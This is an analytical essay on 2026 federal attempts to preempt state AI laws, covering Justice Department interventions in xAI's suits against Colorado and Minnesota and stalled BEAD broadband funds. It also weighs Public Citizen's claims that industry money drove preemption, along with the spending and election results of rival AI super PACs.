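The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it moved to join a suit that xAI had filed against Colorado earlier that month, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department publicly emphasized discrimination more than commerce. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accused states of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology."

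Colorado's law exempted systems that companies used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that this exemption authorized intentional unequal treatment of protected groups without the justification the Constitution requires, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This argument is stronger than the one about commerce because it applies a familiar constitutional rule to a specific clause. But it would not help against most state AI laws, and a court that accepted it might strike only the exemption.

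Colorado's attorney general nevertheless agreed not to enforce the state's AI law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By early July the legislature had replaced the law with a much narrower one. A federal proposal that month against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's old rules, which *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described as already repealed.

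Despite the December 2025 executive order, Minnesota banned AI "nudification," which turns ordinary photographs of people into realistic sexual images, in May 2026. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In August, the Justice Department filed a statement that supported xAI and cited the order. It argued that Minnesota defined intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, so the ban would cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). That difference would support preemption only if Congress had barred states from going further than federal law.

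On September 4, the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI appealed. The ban protects children as well as adults, so the department's filing also showed that the order's exemption for child safety does little to restrain government lawyers.

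### The broadband money

The Commerce Department has not carried out the funding threat. It was due to publish a notice linking BEAD money to state AI laws in March 2026, along with guidance on how states could spend the non-deployment funds. Neither had appeared by late September, and up to $21 billion was still on hold, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a plan within two months, and the program's head had promised guidance by the end of the summer. On September 4, the agency said more guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

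The delay affects states whether or not they have passed AI laws, so a state gains nothing yet by repealing one. It has also annoyed two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, who joined Democratic colleagues in asking for the guidance. States might find the threat harder to ignore if the department published a list, because each would then know what its law was costing it.

California's experience with a different BEAD condition shows how far such a threat could go. The administration offered the state $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 homes and businesses, with a deadline of November 1, 2026. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that in return California would have to stop enforcing its broadband laws for 14 years, including its net neutrality law and its requirement for cheap plans for poor households. That condition concerns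 internet service, which the grant pays for. A condition about AI in hiring would be harder to defend, but a governor who needed the money might accept it rather than spend years in court.

### Did the threat deter states?

Public Citizen's legal analysis said the AI Litigation Task Force was meant to attack state laws early and, ideally, "chill them from being adopted in the first place." The threat of a lawsuit can do that even if the government would lose, because a small state has to pay for its defense and a legislator may prefer to spend the session on something else.

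States enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to the best count so far, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Part of that drop may be unrelated to Trump, because the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Ten other states were still in session when Babwah Brennen counted.

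If fear of losing BEAD funding had stopped states from passing AI laws, the states with the most funding at stake should have been the least likely to pass them. States without new AI laws did have more BEAD funding on average, $921 million against $742 million for states with them. But moving California alone to the group with new laws, as Babwah Brennen expected to do later in the year, would reverse the difference. Republican states were only slightly less likely than Democratic ones to have passed an AI law.

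The order may have had more influence on what states chose to regulate. In the first half of 2026, fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight of them under full Republican control. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. States also passed 28 laws on data centers. Both subjects fall at least partly within the exemptions in Section 8. Babwah Brennen suggests the exemptions may have reassured legislators, though he thinks both subjects would have drawn attention anyway. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, the kind Trump singled out, nearly disappeared from the agenda.

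Colorado's retreat is the strongest evidence of deterrence because it came within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention, but the effect of that intervention is hard to separate from other causes. Colorado had been arguing over the law for years, and governors elsewhere had blocked broad AI bills because they thought them too hard on industry, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The federal suit probably made it easier for Colorado's legislators to do what many people in the state already wanted.

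Where a bill had strong support, the order seems to have made little difference. Illinois almost unanimously passed a law on frontier models that requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York had required. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." Weissman was right about the order's legal power and mostly right that states could keep going, but "bluster" understates what a federal lawsuit can do to a law whose supporters are already divided.

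States can also act against AI companies without passing an AI law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under their states' general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. They accused it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. California followed with a suit accusing OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, which the state Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Trump directed the AI Litigation Task Force against "State AI laws," and the task force would struggle to describe an ordinary ban on deceiving customers as one.

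## Whether industry money explains the push for preemption

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium, a group of technology investors and executives announced a $100 million political network called Leading the Future. The network centers on a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Lisa Gilbert responded the same week in Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*. She called the cryptocurrency industry's election spending in 2024 "successful moneyed corporate corruption" and said other technology companies had learned from it that "big spending in politics pays off in lax regulation and faster-moving legislation." She proposed campaign finance reform as the remedy and did not mention preemption.

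The crypto industry worked mainly through a super PAC called Fairshake, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). It backed friendly candidates in both parties, helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in a California Senate primary. Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a steady value. That fits Gilbert's account, although a Republican government friendly to crypto might have passed the bill anyway.

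Leading the Future openly copied Fairshake. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. The new network cannot explain the first attempt at preemption, which failed before the donors announced the network. But Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of the network's main donors. Public Citizen had to count much more than one super PAC to show that money was behind preemption from the start.

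### What the $1.1 billion includes

Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, did that count during the defense bill fight. *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), published on November 21, put "Big Tech's" spending on influence at $1,127.1 million. Public Citizen uses "Big Tech" to mean large technology companies, and here the term also covers their executives and investors. The figures come from the campaign finance site OpenSecrets, disclosures by Trump's inaugural committee and news reports of pledges.

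| Category | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political spending | $764.5 million | The 2024 election cycle and 2025 up to the report | Donations and pledges, almost all from individual executives and investors |
| Lobbying | $314.0 million | First three quarters of 2025 | Federal lobbying by electronics and internet companies |
| Inauguration and ballroom | $48.6 million | Trump's second inauguration and after | Gifts for the inauguration and the new White House ballroom |

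Elon Musk accounts for $351 million, which is 46 percent of the political spending and 31 percent of the total. Without him, the total would be $776.1 million, and the share of political spending that leaned Republican would fall from 74 percent to 52 percent. Musk's money may still be relevant to state AI laws, since the Justice Department later sided with his company xAI against Colorado and Minnesota. But Musk had many reasons to want Trump elected, and most of the 2024 campaign came before anyone in Congress had proposed a moratorium.

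Another $102.8 million came from donors whom Claypool's table marks as leaning Democratic, including $50 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Gifts to Democrats are unlikely to have driven a Republican effort to override state laws. Claypool counts Jeffrey Yass, who gave $116 million with his wife, as Big Tech because he invests in ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Public Citizen elsewhere calls Yass a conservative megadonor, and he may have had little interest in AI policy.

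The lobbying figure covers everything the two sectors lobbied on, including taxes and trade, and the companies range from Meta to eBay and Samsung. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put lobbying related to AI at almost $130 million for all of 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter, which leaves roughly $90 million for the nine months Claypool covered. That amount is not perfectly comparable with Claypool's figure, because Bloomberg Government counted clients in other industries and may have left out companies' own staff lobbyists.

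The $48.6 million in the smallest category includes $22 million that Google agreed to pay toward the ballroom to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube after the January 6 riot. Claypool disclosed this. A settlement can be a way to please a president, but it is different from a voluntary gift.

The money most clearly meant for AI policy went to Leading the Future, which Claypool did not list separately. According to the donation dates in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, the main donors had given the network about $50.5 million by the day *Robo-Trump* came out, or 4.5 percent of Claypool's total. The full $100 million announced would have been about 9 percent. Claypool listed $50 million for Brockman under "single-issue/bipartisan," but Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm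 Spending Surge* (2026) later reported that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC.

The super PAC money and the AI lobbying together come to about $140 million, an eighth of the $1.1 billion headline figure. That is still a lot to spend on one area of policy. The headline figure is better evidence of how much access the technology industry could afford than of what it spent to get preemption.

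### From donations to policy

Robert Weissman made the causal claim in the press release for Public Citizen's report *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks on State AI Laws* (2025). He said the industry was getting "a massive return on investment" from ballroom gifts, election spending, lobbyists and "inserting tech executives in top administration positions."

Claypool's main example of an appointment was David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. The draft executive order gave Sacks a central role in deciding which state laws to challenge. Sacks was serving as a special government employee, a status for temporary officials who can keep private jobs, and Claypool called him an "AI investor." It is fair to be concerned when an investor helps choose which AI laws the government attacks. But *Robo-Trump* names none of Sacks's holdings, and how serious the conflict was depends on what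 he still owned and which companies stood to gain. Someone who has spent years investing in startups may also sincerely believe that state laws hurt them, so his investments don't establish his motive.

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a later Public Citizen report, found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, though most of them also worked on other issues. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings of a lobbyist with a client. The report concluded that this surge had "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI," but its data show only who lobbied and on what subject, so a hospital chain asking Medicare to pay for AI tools would count the same as Meta asking for a moratorium.

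Preemption failed twice in Congress despite this money, which is a difficulty for Weissman's argument. Lobbyists generally find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, so the industry could have helped block federal rules and still been unable to get rid of the states' rules. The 99–1 vote does not help test whether donations changed anyone's mind, because senators who had taken technology money voted the same way as those who had not.

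J.B. Branch accounted for the defeats by saying, in a Public Citizen release on the expected executive order, that after the Senate's rejection "industry lobbyists are now running to the White House." Such an order requires only the president's agreement, and Trump had benefited directly from the gifts for the inauguration and the ballroom. These gifts make up only 4 percent of Claypool's total. Weissman himself called them "pocket change" in Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech at Expense of Americans*, which described the White House's 2026 legislative framework as "an extraordinary payback." If such small gifts were enough to win Trump's support, the $1.1 billion total matters much less than Public Citizen's headline implied.

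The politicians may also have believed what they said. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in 2026 that state laws were "hurting innovation," and Republicans have favored lighter regulation of business for decades. Donors tend to support people who already agree with them. Their money can help those people win office and make an issue more urgent without changing anyone's opinion. That is still influence, but a weaker kind than Weissman described.

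By August 2026, technology firms that had given heavily to Trump were scrambling to donate to Democrats, partly because they feared subpoenas from a Democratic Congress, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. This suggests that the firms wanted the goodwill of whoever was in power, probably for many purposes besides AI.

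The best evidence that industry shaped the policy itself is that the draft order's argument about interstate commerce closely followed Andreessen Horowitz's wording. The administration was evidently listening to the firm, but the wording cannot show whether it listened because of the donations or because it already agreed.

### Is the industry weaker in the states?

If the industry has more influence in Washington than in state capitals, it has a reason to want decisions made in Washington even if it might not win there. Liz Larson, the South Dakota senator, came close to this argument in the statement Public Citizen published, warning of the "increasing co-mingling of large tech firms and the federal government." An essay in Lawfare argued more directly that Big Tech was trying to stop the states because they were acting.

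A lobbyist's account partly supports them. Greta Joynes, who runs the technology practice at the lobbying firm Brownstein, told Bloomberg Government that clients were choosing to engage at the federal level while "playing Whac-a-Mole" in the states. That describes an industry that has too many legislatures to watch rather than one that is weak in each of them.

The industry has put a lot of money into state politics. Meta committed $65 million to super PACs for state races, by Public Citizen's own count. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first targets and funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Meta was slow to spend much of its money, however. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, recorded only $1.9 million in spending before the general election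 and listed the two largest committees, which held the whole $65 million, as dormant.

Spending does not guarantee success in the states either. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's AI transparency bill, refused to drop it under White House pressure and campaigned against money from AI super PACs. He won election to the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But in New York, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the reporting duties and penalties in the state's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models. So the industry can win in state capitals, but it has to win in a great many of them, while one act of Congress would settle the matter everywhere. That would make preemption attractive even to an industry that won most of its state fights.

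### AI money on the other side

Since late 2025, AI money has also gone to opponents of preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation founded Public First Action in November 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The group runs super PACs for candidates who want safety rules for AI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying that it "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards." A spokesman told CNBC that the group could use the gift only to educate the public on AI policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million.

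The two networks are closer on preemption than their attacks on each other suggest. Leading the Future wants what Vlasto called a "broad, national, consistent framework," but he denied that it opposes state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. It supported the weakened version, then spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who had pushed for the stronger one. Carson, of Public First, said that if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." Public Citizen wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than even a comprehensive federal one, so Public First is at best a partial ally.

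This money also has commercial interests behind it. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic," and some critics think the rules Anthropic wants would help its business. Still, the industry was clearly not united behind preemption, so any explanation based on its money has to distinguish between companies.

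Public Citizen has not always made that distinction. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies said in a public letter that there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI, and asked governments to fund defenses. In Public Citizen's reply, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Branch, by then its director of federal AI governance and technology policy, accused "these same companies" of paying lobbyists to weaken or block the rules that could make people safer, and called the hypocrisy "equal parts staggering and disgusting."

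The charge of hypocrisy fits OpenAI fairly well, since it supported the 2025 moratorium, although the company has tried to distance itself from its executives' donations. It fits Anthropic much less well, given the $20 million. Branch also said that if the threat is serious enough to demand urgent government action, it is serious enough to demand "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability." That argument does not depend on anyone being a hypocrite. A company could answer that it wants those rules from Congress alone, and the dispute would again be about preemption.

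### How the candidates fared

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million of that, in 50 races. The network claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, but its super PACs' filings show $80.8 million. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

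Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries by early July and only one had lost. Many were safe choices, though, and the group did not always campaign on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the network's advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI.

Leading the Future's most expensive race was against Bores, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept one critic out of Congress without gaining an obvious ally, though other legislators may have noticed the opposition Bores faced for writing an AI law.

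In November, the network lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won. Most Republicans whom either camp backed in close races also lost. Democrats did very well that year, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so these results reflect views of Trump and data centers more than views of preemption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

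Even Gilbert's original example looked different by then. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to unseat in 2024, won Ohio's other Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent more than $64 million against him, its most ever on a single race. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. The defeat does not undo the stablecoin law, though, and a lobby that loses elections can still get what it wants from the winners. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left to spend.

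Gilbert's remedy would affect only part of this spending. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), a Public Citizen report published in June 2026, credits her with contributing feedback. It endorses the Abolish Super PACs Act, the DISCLOSE Act and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed corporations to spend directly on federal elections. Disclosure rules could reveal who pays for Build American AI and Public First Action. Limits on super PACs would restrain both networks, including the one that has fought preemption, but would not affect the lobbying or the ballroom gifts.
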